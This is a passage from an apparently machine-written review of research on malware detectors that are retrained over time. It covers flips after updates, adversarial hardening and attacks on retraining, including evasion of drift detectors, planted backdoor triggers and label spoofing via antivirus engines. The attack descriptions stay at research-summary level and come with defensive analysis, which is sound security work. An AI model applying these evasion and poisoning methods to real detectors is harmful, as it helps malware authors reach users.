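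Monotone detectors kept their zero rate through every update because it doesn't depend on what the detector has learned. In MalSets, the final layer calculates each weight w from an unrestricted number θ:

w = ln(1 + e^θ)

The weight is positive for any value of θ. It is about 2.13 when θ is 2 and about 0.05 when θ is −3. An update that lowers θ can therefore bring the weight close to zero but can't make it negative.

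Adversarial training, by contrast, relies on the learned values of the weights for protection. The toy update could change three of them from 0 to −0.6 because the design didn't prevent it. In a monotone version, those weights would have stayed at zero or above, and the detector would have kept flagging the messaging app unless the update cleared it some other way.

The guarantee applies separately to each version of a detector. If April's version flags a trojan, nothing an attacker adds to the app can make that version classify it as benign. But May's version might give the SMS feature less weight and miss the same trojan without any attack. Updates also have to leave the feature extractor intact. If a new extractor stopped reading an app after a certain number of strings, an attacker could add enough benign strings to keep it from reading the malicious ones. The detector as a whole would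 then no longer be monotone, even though its final layer still was.

Robust active learning averaged an F1 of 49.0 in McFadden and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary active learning averaged 49.8. MalSets reached 38.4 in Herzog and colleagues' test, where even the best earlier detector reached only 43.6. The gap between 49.0 and 38.4 doesn't show that monthly hardening is more accurate, because the test periods and detectors differ. A fair comparison would run both defences on the same months and attack each version with newly trained policies.

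### Hardened updates in a Windows study

The closest evidence on detectors that are hardened at each update and then attacked again comes from Windows malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that converts each program file into an image. AdvDA is designed for periods when new labels are scarce. It learns a representation in which old and new programs look as similar as possible, so it can apply what it learned from the old programs to the new ones.

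The researchers trained AdvDA on labelled programs from an earlier period, with malware from March to May 2024, plus 500 programs from the current month, and tested it on the following month's programs. They repeated this for five months, first using July's programs for training and August's for testing. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the previous month of data.

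The two attacks, PGD and MalGuise, are very different. PGD has full access to the detector and makes a small change to every pixel of the image, so the altered image may not correspond to a working program. MalGuise changes the program itself while preserving its functions, which leaves most of the image untouched. It uses the detector's confidence score to guide its next attempt.

Without hardening, PGD always succeeded, while MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute MalGuise's low rate to AdvDA's use of images, in which small local changes have little effect. To check this, they ran MalGuise on a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

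They then hardened each month's updated detector on examples from one attack and tested it against both. Hardening with PGD reduced the success rate of a weak PGD attack to as little as 3.2%, but did not reliably reduce MalGuise's. At two of the three false-alarm limits, MalGuise evaded most of these detectors at least as easily as the original. Hardening with MalGuise reduced its success rate to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time.

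Even a stronger version of the same attack could defeat the hardening. When PGD was allowed to change each pixel four times as much as in training, the best detector hardened with small changes failed about 70% of the time at a 2% false-positive rate. Training with the larger changes reduced the failure rate to 9%, but lowered recall on unmodified malware by 10 to 16 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the operator needs to modify old programs as well as new ones. When only the new ones were modified, the weak PGD attack succeeded 28.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% against the best detector trained on modified versions of both. For MalGuise, the difference was much smaller, at 5.1% compared with 3.2%. Modifying the old programs too left recall 32 to 44 points below that of the unhardened detector and increased the time for each update from about 45 minutes to 18.4 hours, mostly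 to generate modified malware. An operator who relied on the PGD result to defend against MalGuise would therefore lose a lot of recall and time for little added protection.

These figures come only from malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, sometimes fewer than 100 programs in a month. They don't transfer directly to Android detectors that use lists of permissions and API calls. But they raise the question of whether a detector hardened every month against added code would still miss malware whose author hides the malicious features by obfuscation or packing. The Android update experiments don't answer this, because they only added code.

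## Can an update lose malware that the old model caught?

An update that improves a detector on average can still make it miss particular apps that the old version caught. Suppose an operator tests both versions on the same 10,000 malicious apps. The old version catches 9,000 of them and the new one 9,200, so recall rises from 90% to 92%. The individual verdicts are less reassuring:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
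|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version misses | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The 300 apps that only the old version caught are negative flips. For an app x with the correct label y, a negative flip means that

f_old(x) = y and f_new(x) ≠ y

The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of such apps divided by the number tested, here 300 / 10,000 = 3%. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the same fraction for mistakes that the update corrects, here 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

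The change in recall depends only on the difference between the number of malicious apps gained and the number lost. The new version would also reach 92% if it lost no apps and gained 200, or if it lost 800 and gained all 1,000 that the old version missed. An operator who sees only the two recall figures can't tell these updates apart.

An update can also make the detector flag a benign app that the old version passed. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) call these harmful changes "security regression" and are most concerned about the malware that gets through.

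### Resubmitting old malware

A malware author can profit from negative flips without modifying anything. After the update above, one in 30 of the malicious apps that the old version caught (300 of 9,000) gets past the new one. The author doesn't know which, but can try them. With 50 old apps and an independent chance of 1/30 for each, the probability that at least one now passes is

1 − (29/30)^50 ≈ 0.82

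or 82%. The real chance is probably lower for someone whose 50 apps are variants of one trojan, because similar apps tend to flip together.

Old malware is worth resubmitting only if it still works and earns money. Ghiani and colleagues argue that it often does, because a few families dominate Android malware for years and their developers keep releasing new variants. The researchers don't measure how often criminals resubmit old apps.

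Antivirus products also use signatures, which protect against part of this problem. A signature for an exact file still matches that file after the model changes, so the operator could add signatures for all 300 lost apps. But signing an app with a new certificate changes the file's fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. It doesn't change the app's permissions or API calls, so a Drebin-style detector receives the same vector and misses the app again. A signature for a piece of code still matches after the certificate changes, but fails when the malware's developer rewrites that code.

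### Flips and forgetting

Researchers more often measure forgetting, a fall in average performance on older data. For a given set of old apps, it is the best accuracy that any earlier version achieved minus the accuracy of the current version. If the previous version was the best so far, then

forgetting = NFR − PFR

In the example, this gives 3% − 5% = −2%. The updated detector shows no forgetting on average because it catches more of the old malware overall, but it misses 300 apps that the old model caught. A method that prevents forgetting may therefore leave many negative flips.

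### How often Android detectors flip

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in continual learning, in which the operator updates a model with new data and keeps few or no old apps. They consider full retraining impractical for companies that receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

The main tests used two datasets. ELSA has 67,500 benign and 7,500 malicious apps from 2017 to 2019, with apps labeled as malware only if ten antivirus engines agreed. The extended TESSERACT dataset is more than three times as large. The researchers updated a small neural network every three months, using 80% of each quarter's apps for training and 20% for testing, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

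When trained only on the new quarter's apps, the network stopped detecting an average of 3.17% of past and current malware at each update on ELSA, and 2.92% on TESSERACT. These are percentages of all the malware tested. Recall on ELSA was about 84%, so the loss there was closer to 3.8% of the malware that the old version caught.

Established methods for preventing forgetting did not reliably help. Two of them, A-GEM and Synaptic Intelligence, had flip rates of 3.46% and 3.40% on ELSA, slightly worse than taking no precaution. The type of detector mattered more. A linear SVM lost about 6% of malware per update on ELSA, and a deeper network that reads the app's sequence of instructions lost 7.08%.

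Even training on all apps so far left a flip rate of 1.16% on ELSA and 0.54% on TESSERACT, so discarded data is only part of the cause. Training minimises the total error, and a mistake on an old trojan adds no more to that total than a mistake on any other app.

The rates are also per update. With four updates a year at 3% each, up to 12% of the malware could evade at least one new version after the previous version was able to catch it. The share would be smaller if the same apps were lost in more than one update.

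### A penalty for departing from the old model

To reduce flips, Ghiani and colleagues add a penalty called positive-congruent training (PCT), which earlier researchers developed for image recognition. The network produces two outputs for each app, one for "benign" and one for "malware", and the larger one decides the verdict. For each training app, the researchers minimise

loss(f(x), y) + λ × [α + β × c(x)] × D(x)

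where c(x) is 1 if the old model classified the app correctly and 0 if it didn't, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and

D(x) = ½ × (squared distance between the new outputs and the old ones)

With α set to 1 and β to 0.5, the penalty has a weight of 1.5 for apps that the old model classified correctly and 1 for those it misclassified.

If the old model outputs 0 for "benign" and 2 for "malware" on a trojan and the new model reverses them, D is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4 and the penalty is 1.5 × 4 = 6, before multiplying by λ. For a second trojan, which the old model missed, the outputs are 2 and 0. Reversing these corrects the mistake and lowers the ordinary loss, but it still incurs a penalty of 1 × 4 = 4.

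The method compares the two models' outputs on the apps in the update, so it needs the old model but not the old apps. It also works alongside other methods, such as replay, for which the researchers kept 200 old apps.

The table shows malware flip rates and recall, first on past and current quarters and then on current and future quarters. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is an older method that also trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs.

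| Test quarters | Training | ELSA flips | ELSA recall | TESSERACT flips | TESSERACT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and current | New apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| | New apps, PCT | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| | New apps, LwF and replay | 1.29% | 83.5% | 1.51% | 84.9% |
| | All apps so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |
| Current and future | New apps only | 3.08% | 79.3% | 2.09% | 70.8% |
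| | New apps, PCT | 0.84% | 78.5% | 0.76% | 61.9% |
| | New apps, LwF and replay | 1.08% | 78.8% | 1.08% | 71.6% |
| | All apps so far | 1.46% | 80.5% | 1.04% | 71.1% |

On ELSA, PCT removed about two thirds of the flips while lowering recall by less than one point. Higher precision raised F1 on past and current apps from 84.5 to 86.5.

PCT reduced performance much more on TESSERACT, where recall on current and future malware fell by 8.9 points and F1 fell from 75.1 to 70.7. For every 10,000 malicious apps, PCT prevented about 130 negative flips at each update, but the detector missed about 890 more apps overall. On ELSA, PCT halved the instruction-reading network's flips but also reduced its recall on past and current malware from 76.3% to 63.9%. Ghiani and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal, which fits their main ELSA results but not these.

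A detector with a lower flip rate can still miss more old malware. On TESSERACT's past and current quarters, the detector with PCT had fewer flips but missed 18.7% of malware, compared with 15.1% without PCT. A criminal who resubmitted old malware at random would have evaded the detector with PCT more often, because it had never caught many of those apps.

LwF with replay did better on TESSERACT. It removed about half of the flips and left recall as high as before or slightly higher. Operators who can store a few hundred old apps should probably try this first. If they can train on all past apps, they would do even better on past malware.

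The researchers also tested a harder task, sorting malware into 100 families while learning ten new families at a time. PCT reduced the average flip rate of Synaptic Intelligence with replay from 9.8% to 7.4%, which is still far above the 1.5% for training on all families so far. A flip in this test means the malware is assigned to the wrong family, so it may still be detected as malware.

### When only the modified version gets through

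An update can also lose resistance to modified malware. In the toy example, a clean update undid the detector's hardening and let a padded trojan pass. The updated detector still flagged the unmodified trojan, so an ordinary flip test would not detect this loss.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. They attack both versions separately and count a flip when

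no modification found against the old model succeeds, but one found against the new model does

The attack has to be rerun against the new model, because the modification that evades it may differ from those that failed against the old one. Comparing the two versions' attack success rates would show only the net change, just as comparing recall does for ordinary flips.

Angioni and colleagues tested this on seven image classifiers, not malware detectors. Each classifier had a published defence against small pixel changes, and they considered every way of replacing one with another. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old classifier withstood the attack on them but the new one did not. These replacements also changed the network's design, so the rates may not apply to a monthly update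 of the same detector.

Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), extends adversarial training. It starts from the new, more robust model, searches for a harmful modification x′ of each training image, and minimises

γ × loss(f(x′), y) + α × D(f, f_new) + β × r(x′) × D(f, f_old)

Here f is the model in training, each D compares two models' outputs on x′, and r(x′) is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The three weights add up to 1. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps f close to the new model on every input. The third keeps f close to the old model only on inputs the old model classifies correctly, so RCAT does less than PCT to make f copy the old model's mistakes.

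The table gives averages for the ten replacements that Angioni and colleagues studied in detail. They chose these ten because the new model was better on average but had many robustness flips.

| Update | Negative flips | Robustness negative flips | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old model | 2.9% | 4.9% | 39.2% |
| PCT | 1.3% | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| PCT on modified images | 1.7% | 7.1% | 43.6% |
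| RCAT | 1.9% | 4.7% | 39.5% |

PCT more than halved the ordinary flips but tripled the robustness flips. The robustness flips probably increased because PCT continued training on unmodified images, much as clean monthly updates undid the hardening of Android detectors. An operator who added PCT to a hardened Android detector and checked only ordinary flips might make evasion easier without noticing.

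RCAT avoided this damage, but it reduced robustness flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, while the estimated sampling error for a single update was about 0.5 points. In the version published in 2025, Angioni and colleagues added four model replacements on ImageNet, a larger image collection, where the average flip rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. RCAT seems better at preventing new harm than at removing the flips that a replacement causes anyway.

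Very few images went from resisting every attack before the update to being misclassified without any attack after it, at most about 0.03% on the smaller dataset and 0.2% on ImageNet. A test on unmodified samples would therefore have missed nearly all the robustness flips.

Monotone detectors are an exception for additive attacks, because adding features to malware can't lower its score. Testing unmodified old malware is therefore enough to find every robustness flip under these attacks.

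Angioni and colleagues leave malware to future work, and Ghiani and colleagues list RCAT as a possible extension of their Android method. Applying RCAT to malware would at least require a different search for the adversarial example x′, because an attacker can't change an app's features as freely as an image's pixels.

### Hardening a Windows detector without losing detections

Kozák and colleagues studied whether hardening a Windows malware detector against modified malware can make it misclassify files that the old version got right (*Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, 2024). In their experiments, adversarial training caused such flips for both malware and benign programs.

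Kozák and colleagues' malware counts combine modified and unmodified files, so they don't separate ordinary flips from lost robustness. They also reused the same modified files instead of running a new attack on each updated model. This tests whether an attacker's existing files evade detection again after an update, but it probably underestimates what an attacker who adapts could achieve.

They propose an add-on that leaves the old detector in place. In its simplest form, the combined rule is

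malware if the old detector flags the file, or if the add-on does

The combined detector still catches all the malware that the old detector caught, whatever the add-on has learned. It also keeps all of the old detector's false alarms, and the add-on can only create more. If the old detector wrongly flags 90 of 9,000 benign programs and the add-on flags another 45, the total is 135, and retraining the add-on can never bring it below 90.

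### Keeping the old model's mistakes

Any method that keeps a new model close to the old one preserves some of the old model's errors along with its correct verdicts, and the add-on is an extreme case. With PCT, the part of the penalty that applies to all apps, α, seems to cause most of the drop in F1. When Ghiani and colleagues raised α, flips became rarer but F1 fell, while raising β had little effect on F1 except when α was small. An operator could therefore try a lower α and a higher β, which would concentrate the penalty on the old model's correct verdicts.

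The penalty depends on knowing which of the old model's verdicts were right. Ghiani and colleagues assume correct labels, but antivirus engines can take weeks or months to agree on a new app. If a new trojan is still labeled benign when the operator updates the detector, an old model that missed it appears to have been right, and the penalty makes the new model more likely to repeat the mistake.

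How much recall to give up also depends on the threat. Ghiani and colleagues consider protection against flips most useful where the return of old malware would do serious harm, and less useful where malware quickly becomes obsolete. On TESSERACT, the loss was nearly nine points of recall on current and future malware, and an operator would need unusually strong reasons to fear old malware to accept that loss.

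## Can attackers exploit the retraining process?

Operators retrain a detector on recently collected apps, some of which come from attackers. An attacker might therefore influence what the next version learns, either by poisoning the training data or just by releasing modified malware, which the operator then collects and labels correctly.

### From new app to next model

Retraining starts with collecting new samples. Antivirus companies gather them from their customers' devices and from public services that accept files from any internet user (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Jigsaw Puzzle*). An attacker can therefore get apps into the training pool without breaking into any system.

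The operator then selects some of these apps for labelling, usually those the current detector is least sure about. An attacker can try to keep malware out of that selection, or fill it with odd-looking but harmless apps to waste the analysts' time. If such apps took up 300 of 400 monthly labels, only 100 would be left for apps that reflect real changes. As a rough guide to the damage, HCC's F1 in Chen and colleagues' AndroZoo test was nearly six points lower with 100 labels a month than with 400.

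Labels come from analysts or antivirus engines. An attacker can't edit them, but may be able to cause a wrong one. Malware that every engine misses is labeled benign, and a harmless app that contains a fragment of known malware may be labeled malware.

Correctly labelled apps in the training set can still mislead a detector. If many harmless apps share an unusual feature, the detector may learn to treat that feature as a sign that an app is benign. The retrained detector's scores then determine which apps analysts see the next month, so an attacker who plants this mistake can keep analysts from seeing the apps that would correct it.

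### Modified malware in the monthly updates

Herzog and colleagues tested what happens when modified malware enters the updates with correct labels. From January 2022, their attacker, who had full knowledge of the current detector, ran APG on every malicious app. Each modified app replaced the original in the pool from which active learning selected 400 apps a month. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

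In the first variant, APG stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. Such an app lies just past the decision boundary, where the detector's confidence is low, so active learning is likely to select it. In the second variant, the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence also seemed high enough that active learning would not select the app. The attacker estimated this threshold from the previous six months.

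| Detector | F1, no attack | ASR, modified apps kept out of updates | F1, first variant | ASR, first variant | F1, second variant | ASR, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100.0% | 0.0 | 100.0% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100.0% | 5.5 | 85.8% | 3.4 | 90.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100.0% | 7.5 | 79.6% | 7.1 | 72.7% |
| HCC | 38.1 | 100.0% | 7.2 | 82.9% | 2.8 | 90.9% |
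| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100.0% | 17.4 | 55.4% | 17.7 | 49.5% |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 64.4% | 25.2 | 36.2% | 25.8 | 34.4% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100.0% | 32.3 | 26.0% | 34.1 | 20.7% |
| MalSets, unrestricted | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% | 30.3 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0% | 38.4 | 0.0% | 38.4 | 0.0% |

DRMD and the unrestricted version of MalSets benefited most. Every app that the attacker modified and an analyst labelled correctly became an adversarial training example. DRMD's F1 still fell by 11.3 points in the first variant, because this F1 counts the modified malware, and the modifications let a quarter of the malware DRMD would have caught evade detection.

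Drebin gained nothing from the same kind of labels. All the malware it would have caught evaded it, leaving it with no true positives and an F1 of zero. The same happened to the linear SVM that McFadden and colleagues hardened with APG's samples.

The success rate before the change is an average of the monthly rates, while the later rates pool all the months, because some detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps in a month. Suppose 20 of 100 apps evade a detector in one month and two of two in the next. The average is 60%, but the pooled rate is 22 / 102, or about 22%. The different formulas might explain part of RAMDA's improvement, but they can't explain DRMD's. Its earlier average was 100%, which means that every caught app evaded it in every month, so the pooled rate would also have been 100%.

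Avoiding selection raised the attack success rate against HCC from 82.9% to 90.9%, presumably because HCC received fewer useful examples. The rate against DRMD fell further, possibly because the attacker's estimate was sometimes wrong, so analysts still received some heavily modified apps and DRMD learned more from them. DRMD's confidence scores, which active learning uses to choose apps, were also more accurate in the second variant. Their error rose from 9.4 to 17.7 in the first variant but only to 10.0 in the second.

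MalSets had exactly the same F1 in all three tests. Adding to an app cannot lower the score MalSets gives it, so APG probably left the malware unchanged. If so, the test confirms that MalSets resists additive evasion but doesn't show how altered training data affects it. Monotonicity does not prevent poisoning, which Herzog and colleagues leave to future work.

The experiment also assumed that modified malware keeps its correct label. In Scano and colleagues' tests on VirusTotal, modification halved the share of engines that flagged an app. An app originally flagged by 20 engines would still count as malware under the dataset's threshold of two, but one originally flagged by only two or three might enter the training set as benign.

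### Getting past the drift detector as well

If an operator uses a separate drift detector to choose apps for analysts, the attacker has two models to fool. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this setup in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using CADE and Transcendent, each paired with a small neural network that classified the apps. The Android models trained on 45,489 AndroZoo apps from 2019, 4,542 of them malicious. The researchers repeated the tests on Windows programs.

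The analysts inspected the 500 apps with the highest drift scores from a later month, about 12% of that month's Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as benign and the drift detector ranked it below those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training apps and used them to build surrogate models, then calculated one set of features to add to all malware. The attack was carried out in feature space, and any Android feature could be added.

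With 50 added features, the attack got 72.1% of Android malware past the classifier alone, and with 500 it got 98.9% past. But when the attack also had to evade CADE, adding more could lower the success rate. CADE measures how far an app is from the centre of each class and calculates

anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m)

where d is the app's distance from the centre, m is the median distance of the training apps in that class, and b is a constant. The lowest score across the classes counts.

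In a one-dimensional example, benign apps are centred on 0, malware is centred on 10, the classifier's boundary is at 5, and m is 2 for both classes. A trojan that the attacker moves to 1 gets an anomaly score of 0.5/b and looks like an ordinary benign app. If the additions push it to −8, the classifier labels it benign with even higher confidence, but its anomaly score rises to 3/b and CADE may send it to an analyst.

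Transcendent doesn't detect this overshoot. Yang, Lie and Papernot's version measures the distance from a decision boundary, and a trojan at −8 is 13 away from it, so the trojan looks like an unusually clear benign app. Large changes calculated on a surrogate classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. On Windows programs, the attack was much more successful when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation, because the classifier's training doesn't separate benign and malicious programs as widely as CADE's does.

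An operator could run both drift detectors, but an attacker who stops close to the benign centre might still evade both. The drift detector limits how much code the attacker can usefully add. This helps, but it is a weaker restriction than monotonicity.

### Planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the detector to react to a trigger, a particular feature or combination of features. Suppose the toy detector has a seventh feature, a compass, with a weight of zero. The attacker submits many harmless apps that send texts, read contacts and include a compass. Analysts correctly label them benign, and the next update gives the compass a weight of −3.0. A trojan that scores 4.5 is still caught without a compass, but with one it scores

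4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5

and passes. Tests on ordinary malware would look normal because few malicious apps have a compass. (A monotone detector rules out this particular trick, since no feature can have a negative weight.)

Yang, Lie and Papernot planted such apps in the training data, with the same additions as in their evasion attack. After they planted 500 apps, malware with 500 added features evaded the Android classifier 99.98% of the time, only about one percentage point more than the 98.9% without poisoning. Poisoning helped more when the attacker could add just 50 features, with 4,000 planted apps raising the success rate from 72.1% to 87.8%.

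Planting more apps could also backfire on an attacker trying to evade the drift detectors. CADE's encoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct each app and has little room near the benign centre for thousands of similar ones, so it tends to push apps with the trigger outwards, where they look unfamiliar. On Android, their average distance from the centre grew from 1.97 to 2.18 in one setting as the number of planted apps rose from 500 to 4,000. An operator can't rely on this effect, because the distance shrank from 1.03 to 0.87 in another setting, where the attacker calculated the trigger on an ordinary classifier.

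Yang, Chen and colleagues designed a backdoor that is harder to notice because it protects only the attacker's own malware family. The toy compass would let through any malware with a similar score, which makes the backdoor easier to find. Their trigger is supposed to work only in combination with features that the family already has. They look for a set of additions m that minimises

λ₁ × loss(own malware + m, benign) + λ₂ × loss(other malware + m, malware) + λ₃ × loss(benign apps + m, benign) + λ₄ × size of m

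The first three terms penalise wrong reactions to the trigger in each group of apps, and the last keeps the trigger small. The constants λ weight the terms. Since the best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, the attacker improves them in turn on a local copy.

The test used 149,534 apps from 2015 and 2016. Planting about 100 apps, 0.1% of the training set, let between 74.2% and 97.9% of the attacker's malware evade a neural network, depending on which of ten malware families the attacker wanted to protect. The trigger had 17 to 47 features, compared with about 50 in an average app. F1 on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model, so an operator who checked only F1 would not have noticed the attack.

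The backdoor was less selective than its design suggests, since between 8.7% and 66.3% of other families' malware also evaded detection when the trigger was added. In these tests, the attacker had all the training data and the same type of model as the operator. When the attacker had only 10% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 95.4% to 49.4% for one family but only from 97.9% to 95.0% for another.

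These figures count only malware that the clean model caught. Adding dozens of features can be enough to evade a detector, so the figures isolate the effect of the planted apps only if the clean model also catches the malware with the trigger in it. The training and test apps were a random mixture from the same two years, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive a year of drift and further updates.

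### Harmless apps labelled as malware

Label spoofing attacks the labelling step, which triggers leave alone. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) took benign apps and inserted a small file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious but that the app never uses. They put it in a part of the package that Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan don't read. The engines flag the app, but its feature vector stays the same, so the detector's training set gains a benign vector labelled "malware".

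They uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps repackaged without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. Thirteen detections exceed the thresholds of two and four that recent datasets use. A threshold of 15 would exclude many of these apps, but also much real malware that is hard to detect.

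To avoid contaminating public data, Lan and colleagues simulated the effects on detectors by changing labels in their own collection of about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate for different shares of spoofed apps in the training set.

| Detector | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear SVM | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
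| Drebin features, boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

They warn that 1% is enough to make a detector unusable, but in this table it lowers the scores by at most two points. The losses were larger at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the neural network's recall fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. At this setting, that detector missed almost half of the malware even before the attack, and its recall varied by more than 13 points between runs. The whole detector was seriously damaged only at 5% or 10%, and even then the tree-based detectors lost little performance.

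A targeted attack needs far fewer poisoned samples. Lan and colleagues tried to make detectors flag TikTok by adding slightly altered copies of its feature vector, labeled as malware, to the training data. With five copies and a false-positive rate of 1%, four of the five detectors flagged TikTok in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Recall on other apps hardly changed. At the stricter rate of 0.1%, the linear SVM never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, while the two random forests still flagged it in 80% to 90% of runs with five copies. This attack doesn't help malware evade detection, but it could damage a competitor or lead users to ignore warnings.

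Random label errors are much less harmful. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, sorted Windows malware into seven families and changed labels at random. An SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. If 60% are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the six other families, each wrong label gets 10%, so the correct label is still the most common at 40%. With only two labels, the correct one stops being the most common once half are wrong. Spoofed labels are also all wrong in the same direction.

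### How many apps would an attacker need to plant?

The required shares of training data look tiny, but the number of apps an attacker has to submit depends on how the operator chooses training data:

apps planted = apps submitted × chance of selection × chance of the label the attacker needs

If an operator trains on every app that antivirus engines have labelled, a submitted app is almost certain to be selected. All 160 spoofed apps got the wrong label, so about five submissions could be enough to target one app. Making up 10% of a training set of 33,000 apps would take about 3,300 submissions, which an attacker could automate but might find hard to hide.

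Active learning makes it harder to plant apps in the training set because the operator labels only some of the apps collected. In the Hypercube collection, the operator labels 400 of about 4,700 apps a month, or 8.5%. If active learning selected planted apps at the same rate as other apps, an attacker would need to submit about 1,200 to get 100 into the training set. If the operator chose from 300,000 new apps a month, 400 labels would cover only 0.13% of them, and the attacker would need to submit 75,000. An attacker can improve these odds by making the apps look unfamiliar. Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that every app added in the update came from the attacker. Their largest attack used 4,000 planted apps, which would take up all the labels for ten months at 400 a month.

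The effect of planted apps also depends on how the operator updates the model. All three poisoning studies trained detectors on the old and new data together. MalSets instead continues training its existing model each month on only the 400 newly labeled apps, so four planted apps make up 1% of that update. The model retains much of what it learned before, but a planted app may have more influence than its share of the full history suggests. Testing such updates with a realistic number of planted apps would be more informative than another test on a fixed training set.

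### What safeguards cost in time

Each day spent checking training data adds a day to the average exposure to a new malware family. The table starts from the 25 days of exposure that monthly updates and a ten-day label delay already cause. The extra delays are assumptions for illustration, since the attack studies did not measure them.

| Safeguard | Extra delay | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
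| Automatic check of where apps come from | less than a day | 25 days |
| Search for backdoors before release | 3 days | 28 days |
| Second analyst reviews all 400 labels after the first | 5 days | 30 days |
| Hold suspicious apps out of training for a month | 30 days | 55 days, for families held back |

Checking an app's source takes the least time. Changing an app breaks its developer's digital signature, so an operator can compare signatures and reject altered copies of well-known apps such as TikTok. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could do this with a list of genuine signatures. This check doesn't stop an attacker who writes new apps and signs them properly. Limiting the number of training apps from each developer would make that more work, though an attacker could open more accounts.

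Automatic label checks are also quick but can do more harm than the attack. Lan and colleagues tried Deep k-NN, which removes training apps whose labels disagree with those of the most similar apps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it failed to protect TikTok because the planted copies were most similar to one another, so their labels agreed. At a rate of 0.1%, it stopped the attack on MalScan but also reduced MalScan's recall on clean training data from 66.8% to as little as 14.3%. A second analyst would be better at catching spoofed labels, because a person can see that the malicious file is never used. Reviewing a random tenth of the labels would take only half a day. Neither the automatic check nor the analyst would catch a planted trigger, because the apps containing it are labelled correctly.

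Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle doesn't help against label spoofing either. The engines have correctly recognised a malicious file, so there is no reason for their verdicts to change. Holding suspicious apps out of the training set gives the operator time to spot groups of near-identical submissions with conflicting labels. But real new malware also looks unfamiliar, so a hold that catches planted apps will catch some of it too. Operators can limit the harm by blocking an app as soon as an analyst confirms it is malicious, while still keeping it out of the training set until the hold ends. This protects users from that app, though not from new variants.

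Release tests have to check for the specific damage. Running the new version on a list of popular benign apps would show within minutes that it flags TikTok, whereas recall and F1 would not. Backdoors are harder to find because the operator doesn't know the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested MNTD, a method that trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their responses to test inputs. It had an AUC of 0.919 against an earlier backdoor for Windows detectors, meaning it ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of the time. They report that their own selective backdoor evaded MNTD, even when they built the trigger from real code.

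MNTD also needs many example models. In that test, the researchers trained 2,304 clean models and 2,304 backdoored ones, each on a small part of the data. At one minute per model, this would take a single machine 77 hours. Ten machines would finish in under eight hours, so the operator can avoid most of this delay by paying for more computing power. Adding analysts also shortens label reviews, but spending more can't shorten a month-long hold.
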